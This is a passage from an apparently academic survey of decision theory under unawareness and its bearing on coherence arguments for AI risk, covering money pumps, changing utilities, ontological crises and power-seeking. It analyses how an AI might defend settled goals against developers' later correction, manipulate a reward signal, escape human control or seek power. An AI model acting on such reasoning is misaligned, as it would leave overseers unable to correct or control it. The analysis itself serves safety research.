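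Vierø calls the second axiom "perhaps, the most controversial", and it is hard to accept as a general rule. It would require a conservationist whose last three releases each caused an unforeseen disaster to think of the unknown effects of a fourth exactly as she thought of those of the first. Vierø argues that someone who knows nothing about the consequences they haven't discovered can reasonably keep the same outlook after discovering one. That is fair if discoveries are unrelated, but if they are related, an agent does better to learn from its surprises, which means breaking the axiom.

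Even in this model, the agent may abandon its original plan after a discovery, while still thinking that the plan was right given what it knew at the time. Vierø requires plans to be consistent only when the agent looks forward from its present awareness. In her example, investors own a factory that makes plastic for water bottles. Someone might invent a printer that uses the plastic, or find that the plastic is toxic. The investors can plan for "something new" but not for either of these in particular. The model predicts that share prices will swing more widely than they would if awareness never grew.

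Hammond's result therefore implies that the agent maximizes expected utility within each tree. It also keeps the old utilities and the ratios between old probabilities the same from one tree to the next. But it does not limit how much the value of the unknown can change, and over long periods that value may determine most of what the agent does.

### Refusing to commit

If a plan can specify a different action for every circumstance, a standard maximiser has no reason to prefer waiting and deciding later. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, proves that an agent can have such a reason when it knows it may be unaware of something.

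In his example, Hal's mother will buy him a new phone in six months, but she wants instructions today. If Hal is only uncertain about prices and features, he can write a list: buy phone x if it costs less than a certain amount, and otherwise buy phone y. But suppose there is also a phone z that he has never heard of, though he suspects that some such phone exists. He can't put it on the list because he can't name it or say under what conditions he would want it.

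Piermont calls a plan acceptable if the agent knows now that, whatever happens, the plan will prescribe an available option and the agent will not by then know of a better one. He proves the following result for models with finitely many states.

- If the agent is aware of every option in every state, some contingent plan is acceptable.
- If it is not, every contingent plan may be unacceptable.
- If every contingent plan is unacceptable, the agent knows that it may be unaware of something.

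So an agent that would rather pay to wait than commit to any plan, however detailed, must suspect that its list is incomplete, because uncertainty alone can't explain its choice. An experimenter could test for this behaviour without mentioning the missing option. They could ask Hal to write his own best plan and name the sum he would need to be paid to commit to it, which would be zero if he were fully aware.

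This doesn't refute Hammond, because an agent can assign a subjective value to waiting, as to any other option. Suppose Hal's best plan is worth 10 and he thinks there is a one in ten chance that he will hear about a phone worth 15. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 15 = 10.5, so he would pay up to 0.5 for it. But if there is no other phone, somebody who knows that could sell him the same delay again and again. Hal would end up with the phone he could have had at the start, and less money. This looks just like a money pump, but Hal's only failing is that he knows less than the seller.

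Piermont's second example shows how much a single discovery can change an agent's view of the unknown. Hal's mother offers him a programming job, which he will compare with developing his own app. Two states are equally likely, and neither Hal nor his mother yet knows which will occur. Hal knows two programming languages and values his own project at 3 in the first state and 4 in the second. His mother knows of a third language that would suit them both better in the second state. If she mentions it, Hal realises how much he may be missing, and he then values his own project at 6 in the first state and 5 in the second.

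The best contract that keeps the new language secret is worth 3 on average to Hal's mother. If she reveals the language, she has to pay Hal so much more that her average falls to 2.5. So she keeps it secret, although both would be better off using the new language without any extra payment than they are under the secret contract. Hearing of the language would double Hal's valuation for the first state from 3 to 6, even though the language is worth only 2 to him in that state. The increase comes entirely from what he would then imagine he might discover next. Piermont's model, like Hammond's, leaves the size of such jumps to the agent.

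### A third offer that nobody mentioned

The money pump against incomplete preferences looked weak because an agent could avoid it either by remembering what it had turned down or by examining the whole decision tree. These two methods no longer give the same result when the tree grows unexpectedly.

In Chang's pump, an agent that has swapped the egg for the album refuses to trade it for the egg minus a dollar under both Thornley's original rule and Petersen's. Suppose a stranger then makes a third offer, which the agent could not have foreseen, to trade the egg minus 50 cents for the album.

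Thornley's rule still works, because it needs only a record of past offers. The agent gave up the egg, so it refuses the egg minus 50 cents, which is worse. Petersen's rule, applied to the tree as the agent first drew it, lets the agent accept. The agent does not rank the album against the egg minus 50 cents, and no earlier tree contained a plan that ended with the egg minus 50 cents, so that plan was never dominated. The agent can fix this by redrawing the tree from the beginning with the third offer included, but then it also relies on its memory.

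Relying on memory also creates a difficulty. Suppose the stranger's offer comes with news that the album is about to burn, so the agent must choose between the egg minus 50 cents and nothing. It prefers the egg minus 50 cents to nothing, but it ranks both below the egg it gave up. Thornley's argument excluded this case by assuming foresight.

| Choice at the third offer | Thornley's original rule | Petersen's rule, original tree | Petersen's rule, redrawn tree |
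|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the album, or take the egg minus 50 cents | Refuses the egg | May take the egg | Refuses the egg |
| Lose the album, or take the egg minus 50 cents | Forbids both | Takes the egg | Leaves no permitted plan |

A simple repair is to have the agent avoid anything worse than what it has refused if it can, and otherwise choose the best of what is left. With that addition, the rule gives a sensible answer in both rows without requiring foresight.

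No rule helps with gains that the agent couldn't have foreseen. If it had kept the egg, it might have found out later that the stranger was giving everyone who held the album an egg and an extra dollar, and it would have missed something it prefers. An expected utility maximiser that scored the egg above the album would have missed it too.

Maximisers have one advantage. If an agent has fixed scores for the things it might hold, and trades only when the score rises, then no series of trades in those things can leave it with something it ranks below what it started with. The agent doesn't need to foresee the offers or remember past ones. This is a good argument for complete preferences when offers are unexpected, although an agent that leaves some pairs of options unranked can get much the same protection by keeping a record of the options it has refused.

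The advantage disappears when the scores depend on possibilities the agent is unaware of. If the agent with two routes holds a ticket for the closed one and values the continuation of the open route at 3, the open route is worth 11 to it and the closed one 10, so it pays 0.5 to exchange its ticket for one for the open route. Then it discovers something it had never considered, and its evaluation of the continuation falls to 1. The open route is now worth 9, so the agent accepts an unexpected offer to switch back for another 0.5. It ends up with its original ticket and is 1 worse off, even though it maximised expected utility at both points and both exchanges were reasonable given what it knew.

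Whether this agent followed a dominated strategy depends on what counts as a strategy. In hindsight, it could have kept its ticket and ended up better off. But a strategy is something an agent can choose, and when this agent bought the second ticket, it could not have described a plan that included the discovery and the return. Hammond does not count such losses as predictably regrettable, and Gustafsson does not count them as the result of money pumps, because he requires that the agent know the whole set-up.

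Counting them anyway would not help the coherence argument, because maximisers are liable to them too. If they don't count, step 1 covers only the offers an agent could have listed.

Nobody could have foreseen the offer of the egg minus 50 cents, but once it is made, the agent can still refuse it and keep the album. An AI system that kept losing money in this way would have a defect worth fixing. Its developers could fix it by having the system record the offers it has refused, without making it rank the egg against the album.

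## Utility functions when the agent's concepts change

The agent that paid to switch routes and then paid to switch back had changed its estimate of what lay beyond the open route, but not its scores for outcomes it could already describe. In Hammond's theory, those scores stay fixed as trees grow. Coherence arguments also rely on fixed scores, because they treat an advanced AI as having one utility function over time. But a utility function scores outcomes as the agent describes them. When those descriptions change, the agent needs new scores, and the old scores may not determine the new ones, even if the agent maximises expected utility at every moment.

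### One goal, two extensions

Suppose an AI system has to get a garage cleared. It scores "task done" at 1 and "task not done" at 0, so it values each removal firm at the probability p that the firm will finish the job. Then it finds that "done" covers two cases, putting the contents in storage and taking them to landfill. Every firm it has considered so far is equally likely to do either.

The system now needs a score s for storage and a score d for landfill. A firm that finishes the job with probability p has an expected utility of

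p × (s + d) / 2,

which equals the old value p whenever s + d = 2. Scores of (1, 1) meet this condition, and so do (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3). All of them reproduce every ranking the system has made so far. But they disagree about new firms that always store or always dump, such as C and D below.

| Firm | Storage | Landfill | Not done | Value with (1, 1) | Value with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
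| A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| D | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 0 |

The system hires D with (1, 1) and C with (2, 0). In the second case, it values D no more than leaving the garage full. Someone with a perfect record of its earlier choices could not have predicted which firm it would hire.

Only equal scores, such as (1, 1), preserve the old rankings however the odds divide between the two cases of "done". Suppose the system also learns that B stores the contents nine times out of ten. With (2, 0), B is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.26, which puts it above A and overturns an old ranking. But if a faithful extension had to use equal scores, an agent could never come to care about a distinction it learned late. A conservationist who finds that "cactus eradicated" covers both a success and an ecological disaster should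 not keep scoring the two equally.

The threat of losses doesn't determine which pair of scores the system should adopt. Like the patient who had to put a value on the unknown, the system can avoid paying to switch back and forth by sticking to either pair. A trader who already knew about landfill could also profit from the system's discovery of it. Beforehand, the trader pays the system 0.01 to swap a guarantee of storage for a guarantee of landfill. The system accepts because it sees both as guarantees of "done". If it later adopts (2, 0), it will pay up to 2 to swap back. Scores of (1, 1) would protect it, but Gustafsson's condition excludes this trap because the trader knows something that the system doesn't.

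### What the theorems hold fixed

Karni and Vierø, who proposed reverse Bayesianism for probabilities, link old and new utilities with an axiom they call invariant risk preferences. It requires that an agent's ranking of lotteries over outcomes it already knew stay the same when its awareness grows. Together with the usual axioms, this implies that the old and new utility functions give each of these lotteries the same expected utility, once both functions use the same zero and unit.

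The axiom leaves open the utility of any new outcome. Karni and Vierø give the example of syphilis, which arrived in Europe after Columbus's voyages and added a consequence of sex that Europeans had not known about. Under the axiom, Europeans should have kept ranking gambles among familiar diseases as before, but it doesn't determine how bad they should have considered syphilis.

The model adds new outcomes but never splits existing ones, so it doesn't cover the garage example. A natural extension would treat the old outcome "done" as an even gamble between storage and landfill. Invariant risk preferences would then require the scores for storage and landfill to average 1, and both (1, 1) and (2, 0) meet that requirement.

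Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, allows outcomes and states to split, merge, appear and disappear. For example, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island may fail to foresee a tsunami at all, or may think of "a tsunami" without distinguishing the directions it could come from. Dietrich adapts Savage's six axioms to these changes and proves that an agent satisfies the adapted axioms exactly when it maximises expected utility at each level of awareness and follows three rules as its awareness changes.

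1. Outcomes that keep their old descriptions keep their relative utilities. The agent may change the zero and unit of its scale, but nothing else about these scores.
2. Events that keep their old descriptions obey reverse Bayesianism.
3. Enough events, such as sequences of coin tosses, have the same probability however the agent describes the world.

The first rule constrains the scores very little in the garage example. "Done" has split, so "not done" is the only outcome that keeps its old description, and shifting the zero point can make any score for a single outcome fit the rule. The rule therefore allows (1, 1) and (2, 0), but also (−1, −1), which would make the system prefer to leave the garage full. With two surviving outcomes, the rule preserves only their order, and it preserves how much better one is than another only when at least three survive.

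This can leave an agent without a single utility function even if it obeys the rule at every change. Suppose an agent's concepts change twice, and its scores at each stage are as follows.

| Stage | Nothing | Extra pound | Extra hour | Extra shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Second | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Third | 0 | – | 2 | 1 |

Any two stages have only two outcomes in common, and the agent ranks them in the same order at both stages, so it obeys the first rule at every stage. But no single set of scores fits all three stages. Across the first two, an hour and a shelf are each worth a pound, but in the third an hour is worth two shelves. Dietrich proves that a common scale exists if all the stages share at least two outcomes.

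He also describes a stricter kind of agent, which he calls classical, whose score for a coarse outcome is always the probability-weighted average of its scores for the finer outcomes inside it. This rules out (−1, −1) but still allows both (1, 1) and (2, 0). Dietrich doesn't derive the condition from his axioms, and he doubts that it describes a realistic agent. It is hard to see why an agent that could already evaluate storage and landfill separately would have thought only of "done".

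*Revealed Unawareness* (Schipper 2010) imposes even less. The agent has a separate utility function and set of probabilities for each level of awareness, and at any one level it satisfies the standard axioms and maximises expected utility. The theorem does not link these utility functions, so an agent may prefer A to B at one level and B to A at another. Schipper gives the example of someone whose favourite food is onions, and who then hears that a doctor suspects onions of causing a fatal disease. An additional axiom would keep the ranking of lotteries the same at every level, but Schipper doubts that it holds in reality "except in rather special cases".

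A defender of invariant risk preferences could answer that "eating onions" was always an act with uncertain consequences, not a proper outcome, and that the person's ranking of health and illness hasn't changed. This is reasonable, but it requires outcomes that already include everything the agent could come to care about. Savage's Jones didn't have such outcomes, since his convertible was really a gamble on the weather. An agent in a large world usually won't have them either.

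In Schipper's model, an observer can detect that an agent lacks a concept. Suppose the buyer of a firm can choose among three contracts that differ only in how they treat a possible lawsuit. In the first, the buyer bears the cost of the lawsuit. In the second, the seller bears it. The third is the same as the second, except that the buyer pays the seller extra if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who is sure there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between the first two contracts but prefers the second to the third. A buyer who is indifferent among all three has not thought of the lawsuit. A similar test could show that the garage system had no concept of landfill, but not how the system would score landfill once it had the concept. Offering the contracts might also make the system think of landfill.

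### Carrying a goal into a new model

These theorems describe how an agent's preferences may change, but a designer needs a procedure that produces the new utilities. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed one for an AI that replaces its whole model of the world. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model without atoms, its utility function no longer refers to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

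Defining utility over the agent's own observations avoids the crisis, because the agent can describe them in the same way whatever model it uses. AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

His alternative is to translate the new model's states into the old model's. The procedure applies to models with finitely many hidden states. In these models, the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state, and each state determines the probabilities of what the agent observes.

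1. Assign to each new state a set of probabilities over the old states, and to each old state a set of probabilities over the new ones.
2. Test the translation by taking a state in one model, translating it into the other, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back. Compare this with the first model's own prediction, and compare the two models' predictions about observations in a similar way.
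3. Adjust the probabilities to make the total mismatch as small as possible.
4. Score each new state by the average score of the old states it translates into.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and matched the new middle position with each of the two old inner positions about half the time. The right-hand end therefore kept its score of 1 and every other position scored 0. If the old positions had scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would have scored about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

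The procedure keeps the old scores fixed and makes each new score an average of them, so no new state can score higher than the best old state or lower than the worst. In the garage example, the best old score was 1, so the procedure could never produce (2, 0). If storage and landfill both translate into "done", it produces (1, 1).

This procedure chooses between the two extensions by matching states that behave alike and look alike to the agent's sensors, without regard to what anyone values. If the garage is equally empty either way, the match will be close, and the system will treat landfill as a complete success. De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc, limited to one class of models and too slow for large ones. His program also found several different solutions that no small adjustment could improve, so two runs could give the same AI different goals.

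### Which goal would an AI protect?

Omohundro's chess robot protects its utility function because a future self with a different one would win fewer games. Likewise, the garage system has a clear reason to resist some changes. If someone plans to reverse its scores so that it prefers the garage full, it can already judge the result as bad using its current scores.

However, the current scores don't favour either (1, 1) or (2, 0), so the system can't preserve its goal simply by refusing to change it. If it doesn't score storage and landfill at all, it can't compare C with D.

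A maximiser may even have a reason to welcome such changes. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that an agent does better on average if it refines its values before choosing, provided that refinement uses up nothing of value. Suppose the system can bring about either case of "done", but hasn't yet worked out how much it cares about the difference. It assigns a 50 per cent chance to the scores (1, 1) and 25 per cent each to (2, 0) and (0, 2). If it acts without thinking further, it gets 1 on average. If it thinks first and then picks the better case, it gets 1 half the time and 2 the other half, averaging 1.5. It should therefore think first unless doing so would lower its average score by more than 0.5.

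The proof requires the agent to think that the two cases might differ in value, and its current score to equal the average score it expects after refinement. The second condition resembles Steele and Stefánsson's Awareness Reflection, but for utilities. It doesn't hold if someone is about to replace the agent's goal with an unrelated one, so the result gives the agent no reason to welcome the replacement. London and Mohseni restrict their model to agents that specify more precisely what they already value. They write that coherence arguments "assume a settled utility function", and conclude that a rational agent should refine first and maximise afterwards.

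But once the system has settled on scores, it again has a reason to protect them. With (1, 1), it would hire D, which it values at 0.9. If its scores changed to (2, 0), it would hire C instead, which is worth only 0.6 by its original scores, so it would lose 0.3. A system that had settled on (2, 0) would lose more by changing to (1, 1), because it would then hire D instead of C, and by its original scores C is worth 1.2 and D is worth 0.

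The prediction that an AI will protect its goals therefore holds for distinctions it has already scored, but not for those it has yet to discover. Developers can tell the system that landfill is unacceptable without contradicting anything it wants, as long as they do so before it has scored landfill. After that, they may be asking it to give up a goal it has reason to defend. They may have very little time, since a system that uses a procedure like de Blanc's would score the new cases as soon as it changed its model.

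### The argument from open-ended discovery

The LessWrong forum essay *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* goes further, arguing that a system capable of new discoveries can't rank its aims coherently at all. It offers this as an answer to Yudkowsky's challenge to describe an agent that isn't coherent but still avoids dominated strategies.

The argument begins with a simplified AI that has three functions. The first sorts signals from the world into internal variables. The second builds a model that predicts each variable from the others. The third ranks combinations of inputs and predictive functions, which the author describes in the comments as possible plans. The model can take inputs that the system has never observed, just as people who have seen frogs and bathrooms can imagine a frog in a bathroom. With such inputs, one plan might lead to the best result on the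 system's list, the fourth best or the tenth, and the system has no information about which is more likely. The author concludes that the plan has no single place in the ranking.

The essay's main example is a scientist who decides to search for alien life. The search could lead to an invasion, a peaceful first contact, or a Nobel prize and nothing else. The scientist ranks these results very differently and can't tell which is best supported, but searches anyway for the thrill of discovery. According to the essay, this choice is incoherent but not dominated, because the scientist gets the search itself. The essay also uses a definition from Google DeepMind researchers, who call a system open-ended if an observer finds its output novel and learnable. A superintelligence would have to be open-ended, so like the scientist, it would have to pursue aims whose results it can't yet specify.

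One reader pointed out that the essay's formal model never specifies each function's inputs and outputs. Another noticed that it uses the same letter for two functions, and asked what was supposed to vary. A function that is given the values of all the variables can "predict" the first one by returning it. This reader had also expected the third function to rank states of the world, regardless of what data the system receives. The author replied that nobody can rank states of the world, only representations of them. That is a fair point about agents with limited concepts, but it doesn't show that a ranking of representations must be inconsistent. The formal model therefore adds little to the example of the scientist.

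The obvious reply to that example is that the search is a lottery, which has a single place in the ranking, like the traveller's ticket to either Cardiff or Amsterdam. Suppose the search has a 1 per cent chance of leading to an invasion, worth −100, a 2 per cent chance of leading to peaceful contact, worth 200, and a 97 per cent chance of leading to an ordinary career in research, worth 4. Its expected utility is then −1 + 4 + 3.88 = 6.88, so a scientist who values another career at 5 should choose the search.

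The essay anticipates this reply and rejects it, arguing that the scientist has no basis for the probabilities, that averaging is only one of many ways to reduce a range to a number, and that even the range is unknown. DiGiovanni raises much the same objections to assigning precise values to unforeseen possibilities. These objections are reasonable, but they don't establish incoherence, because the scientist can either stick to arbitrary numbers or decline to rank the search against other careers.

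The scientist's love of discovery doesn't help the argument either, because a utility function can fit the choice to search for its own sake by giving searching a high score. The essay responds in a footnote that this depends on how finely one divides the scientist's actions into separate choices. To meet Yudkowsky's challenge, the essay would have to specify a pattern of choices that no utility function fits, as Thornley's example of the egg and the album does.

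Open-ended discovery does cause a problem that the lottery reply doesn't address, because the reply takes the list of outcomes and their scores as given. Suppose the search succeeds, and the scientist learns that "peaceful contact" covers two cases, an exchange of knowledge between equals and a slow slide into dependence on the visitors. If the two are equally likely, scores of (200, 200) and (400, 0) both fit the original decision to search, but they can lead to different answers to the visitors' first offer of help. A system designed to make discoveries would face such choices more often than one that clears garages, and its earlier utility function would be a poorer guide to what it does next.

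## Whether avoiding losses makes an AI pursue goals

An AI whose utility function changes as it learns could still be dangerous, because the need to avoid losses might keep pushing it towards consistency, and consistency might make it pursue goals. Step 2 of the coherence argument is the forecast that advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies, and step 4 is the inference that a maximiser will pursue goals.

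### How strong is the pressure towards consistency?

Bales accepts that work on making AI competent will probably make it harder to exploit, but doubts that it will make exploitation impossible. Companies also face strong pressure to decide well, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. In principle, a rival could money-pump this board. Boards presumably keep voting this way because rivals rarely exploit them, or because the benefits of voting outweigh the risk.

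Making a system's preferences consistent also takes effort that developers could put into teaching it about financial markets, which might save it more money. Fixing a cycle can even be a mistake by the system's own preferences. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and can build a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor will pay to get A in place of C. The original AI prefers C to A, so by its preferences the successor is paying for a worse outcome.

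Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways the threat of losses could make real systems more consistent. A system might reform itself, the process that produces it might favour consistency, or consistent systems might outcompete the rest. Grace doesn't know how strong these forces are, but points out that hundreds of thousands of years of them have not made humans consistent, since people still make the choices Allais described.

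The first route depends on the four conditions that AI Impacts set out: the AI must detect the loss, the loss must be large enough, and the AI must be both motivated and able to change. Unawareness makes all four harder to meet.

A system can detect a cycle in its preferences among three pizza toppings by comparing its rankings of them, but it can't check its rankings of options it has never thought of. It may also misread the losses it does notice. The agent that paid to switch to the open route and then paid to switch back left the same trading record as an agent with cyclic preferences, although it switched back only because it had learned something in between. If it tried to fix this by refusing ever to reverse a purchase, it would lose the benefit of later discoveries.

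To decide whether a repair is worth making, the system has to estimate how often it will meet offers that exploit the fault. It can do this for trades it sees every day, but it can only guess for kinds of trade it has never met. Other weaknesses may also matter more. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 through a cycle in its preferences, and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 because it has overlooked some fact about its surroundings. If an hour's work would remove either risk, removing the cycle saves 1 on average, while exploring its surroundings saves 10.

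The third condition, motivation, fails if the system attributes the loss to something other than its preferences. As EJT notes, an agent that didn't know which trades were coming can attribute its dominated strategy to that lack of knowledge. The loss then gives it a reason to learn more, but not to change its preferences.

Finally, a system that can rewrite its preferences may not succeed in making them consistent. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices a conflict about oranges and pears, and lowers the value of oranges to match pears. But it now prefers bananas to oranges, so the cycle remains. Discovering new options also adds comparisons. Ten options make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so a system that had perfectly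 ordered its first ten options would have 145 comparisons left after discovering ten more.

The pressure is therefore strongest for choices that a system or its developers see often. Bales, who does not consider unawareness, similarly suggests that AI will come closest to avoiding exploitation in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. This is not enough to support the coherence argument, because its most worrying predictions concern rare situations, such as an AI's first real chance to escape human control.

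### Could anyone exploit the gap?

An AI can lose to a money pump only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the goods. An AI's preferences may be easier to discover than a person's, because an adversary with a copy of the system could try thousands of sequences of offers on the copy before approaching the original. The adversary could also find out which concepts the system lacks.

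But an adversary who knows something the system doesn't can exploit it even if it is consistent. Bales observes that people usually exploit each other through threats, false information or superior knowledge, and obeying the axioms doesn't protect against these. A seller who knows that a mine has flooded can sell it to a consistent buyer who has never thought of flooding. The buyer's best protection is to learn about mines, or to be wary of sellers who know more about them.

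Losses can also happen without an adversary, as they did to Omohundro's driver who went in circles between three cities. The risk of such losses gives an AI a good reason to have consistent preferences about places it often travels between, but a much weaker reason to have them about things it rarely trades. It is unlikely to receive, by chance, the sequence of offers that would lead to a loss.

### Any behaviour maximises something

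Suppose step 2 is true anyway, and advanced AI behaves like a maximiser. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this implies nothing about goals, because an observer can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that does nothing but twitch. The observer can define utility over the robot's whole history instead of over the state of the world. If h is everything that has happened so far and a is the next action, let

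U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the robot twitches left, then right, then left. It scores a point for each twitch, for a total of 3, and each of the seven other possible sequences scores less. The robot perfectly maximises this scoring function, and no one can get it to give up a point. Yet it doesn't gather resources or resist being switched off.

The same method can excuse behaviour that looks like the result of a money pump. Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home, when the customer simply wanted to spend time in Paris. Likewise, the pizza eater who paid a penny and ended up with the original slice might have wanted a mushroom slice that had changed hands three times. The theorems allow this because they don't restrict what an outcome can include.

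Shah also pointed out that an AI that could predict everything perfectly would have no use for probabilities, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would require only that it rank outcomes consistently. If advanced AI is dangerous, it should also be dangerous when it can predict everything, but it is hard to see how a consistent ranking could by itself imply that an AI will seize power.

Shah argued that the danger from advanced AI depends on a further premise, that the AI cares about certain kinds of outcome. Shah did not conclude that advanced AI will be harmless. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* assumed this premise by defining an AI as a system that tries to accomplish goals in the world.

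Training could make the premise true. If developers reward a system for results, those rewards will tend to eliminate behavior like twitching and travelling in circles, even though some utility function over histories fits both. But the prediction then depends mostly on how developers train AI, and much less on the theorems. Training also leaves some of the system's preferences undetermined. If developers reward it for clearing garages, regardless of whether the contents go to storage or landfill, the rewards don't determine which of the two it will prefer once it can tell them apart.

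### Conflict inside the system

Grace replies to Shah that consistency could make goal-directed behaviour more likely even if it doesn't logically require it. She adds that behaviour that looks consistent from outside may come from conflicting preferences inside the system.

To illustrate the second reply, Grace describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happily chatting. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so they haven't set off. Both cars are behaving the same way, but the second will probably leave once the couple settles the argument. A twitching creature could be in either position. If it wants something else and twitches because of an internal conflict, it has a reason to change, even though an observer can invent a utility function that fits every twitch.

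In another of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wanted to save money and get a better membership, and weighed these aims differently each time, it has a reason to change how it weighs them.

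Grace expects such reforms to remove conflicts without creating strange new goals. For example, a creature that will trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones is likely to settle on one rate, such as twelve, and much less likely to start wanting a particular sequence of trades. With a fixed rate, it would waste less and so pursue balls more effectively. Grace concludes that pressure towards consistency is probably also pressure towards pursuing goals, though its strength is unknown.

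This is a good answer to the claim that consistency makes no difference to behaviour, but the creature doesn't have to settle on a single exchange rate between red and blue balls. Without one, it might trade fifteen blue balls for a red one and later trade the red one back for ten, losing five. A creature that follows Thornley's rule remembers that it could have kept the fifteen, so it refuses the second trade. It avoids the loss and still keeps its range of acceptable rates. A range may also be more sensible if the creature doesn't yet know what red balls are good for.

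### Fixing what counts as the goal

Shah's construction works because it lets utility depend on anything, including the robot's own movements. Wentworth's *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) removes this freedom by allowing only the state of the world at a fixed final time to have value. Each state and action together determine the next state, and the agent always knows which state it is in. The value of being in state S at time t is then the best value it can reach from there:

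V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1),

where S′ ranges over the states that the agent can reach in one step.

Imagine a robot that can move between any two of a kitchen, a hall and a garden in one step, but always stays where it is. Suppose it is pursuing a goal about where it ends up. It stays in the kitchen when it could go to the garden, so the kitchen must be at least as good as the garden. It also stays in the garden when it could go to the kitchen, so the garden must be at least as good as the kitchen. The same reasoning applies to the hall, so all three must be equally good. The only goal about where it ends up that fits the robot's behaviour is therefore the trivial one, on which its final location makes no difference.

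More generally, if the robot sometimes passes up one final state for another and sometimes does the reverse, the two must have the same value. The theorem is that a policy fits only the trivial goal exactly when such reversals link all the final states, directly or in a chain. Nobody has to offer the robot any trades, so the complaint that money pumps are rare in real life doesn't apply. The theorem also shows that "pursuing a goal" rules out some behaviour.

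Wentworth acknowledges that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in. Unawareness causes a different problem. Suppose the robot always ends up in the kitchen until it learns that the garden has a charging point, and in the garden after that. An observer who records only its location sees a reversal and infers that it values the two places equally. The observer could avoid this by including the robot's awareness in the description of each state. But then the theorem deals with separate rankings for the unaware and aware robot, and doesn't connect them.

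The test is also stricter than a ban on losses, since Thornley's agent fails it without ever following a dominated strategy. The agent sometimes chooses the album over the egg and sometimes the egg over the album, and it does the same with the album and the egg minus a dollar. If only final possessions count, a goal that fits these choices must value all three items equally, so only the trivial goal fits. Yet the agent always prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar and never gives up the first for the second.

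### Describing a maximiser and deciding like one

*Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) stresses that a utility function that fits an agent's choices doesn't necessarily show how the agent makes them. If an agent avoids dominated strategies, it follows at most that someone could model it with some set of probabilities and utilities. The agent needn't store those numbers or calculate with them, and they may be unrelated to what it believes. For example, an agent could decide using imprecise credences and Petersen's rule, and an observer might still be able to fit a single probability function to its choices afterwards.

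Bales is right that this distinction doesn't matter for predicting behaviour if the description covers every situation the AI will face, but a description fitted to past choices doesn't cover all of them.

Suppose two robots keep the same house equally tidy. One follows a large set of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". The other uses a model of the house to search for actions that will make it tidy. Both robots' behaviour so far can be described as maximising tidiness. Then somebody leaves a pile of clothes behind a locked door. The second robot may look for the key, but the first has no reflex for locked doors and does nothing useful. Grace uses the term "weak pseudo-agents" for systems like the first robot, which reliably push towards an outcome in familiar surroundings but don't look for new ways to achieve it.

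Whether an AI will gather resources or resist being switched off depends on this difference, because both are means that it may never have used before. Clifton and DiGiovanni make a similar point about rules of thumb: past success is evidence of future success only if similar mechanisms will be at work. Someone who wants to know what an AI will do in a new situation therefore needs evidence about how it chooses. ("How consistent present AI systems are" covers measurements of real systems.)

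### When does a maximiser seek power?

Whether an AI will want power is a separate question from whether it will search for ways to achieve its goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the most general analysis of whether it will want power. He models situations as finite decision trees that end in one of at least three known outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility and is certain that its utilities will never change. To represent an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome, and excludes agents that value all outcomes equally.

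Tarsney measures power by the lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. The table gives his predictions for an agent that has random goals and must choose between a stronger and a weaker position.

| What the stronger position offers | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the weaker one offers, and at least one more | Is more likely to choose the stronger position |
| Every lottery that the weaker one offers, and every small variation on each of them | Chooses the stronger position with probability 1 |
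| The same as in the first row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose the stronger position |
| The same as in the second row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | Is more likely to choose the stronger position |

For example, suppose the weaker position guarantees outcome A and the stronger one lets the agent choose between A and B. An agent that prefers B takes the stronger position. One that prefers A can get A from either position, so it chooses by coin toss. If the two preferences are equally likely, the agent takes the stronger position three times out of four.

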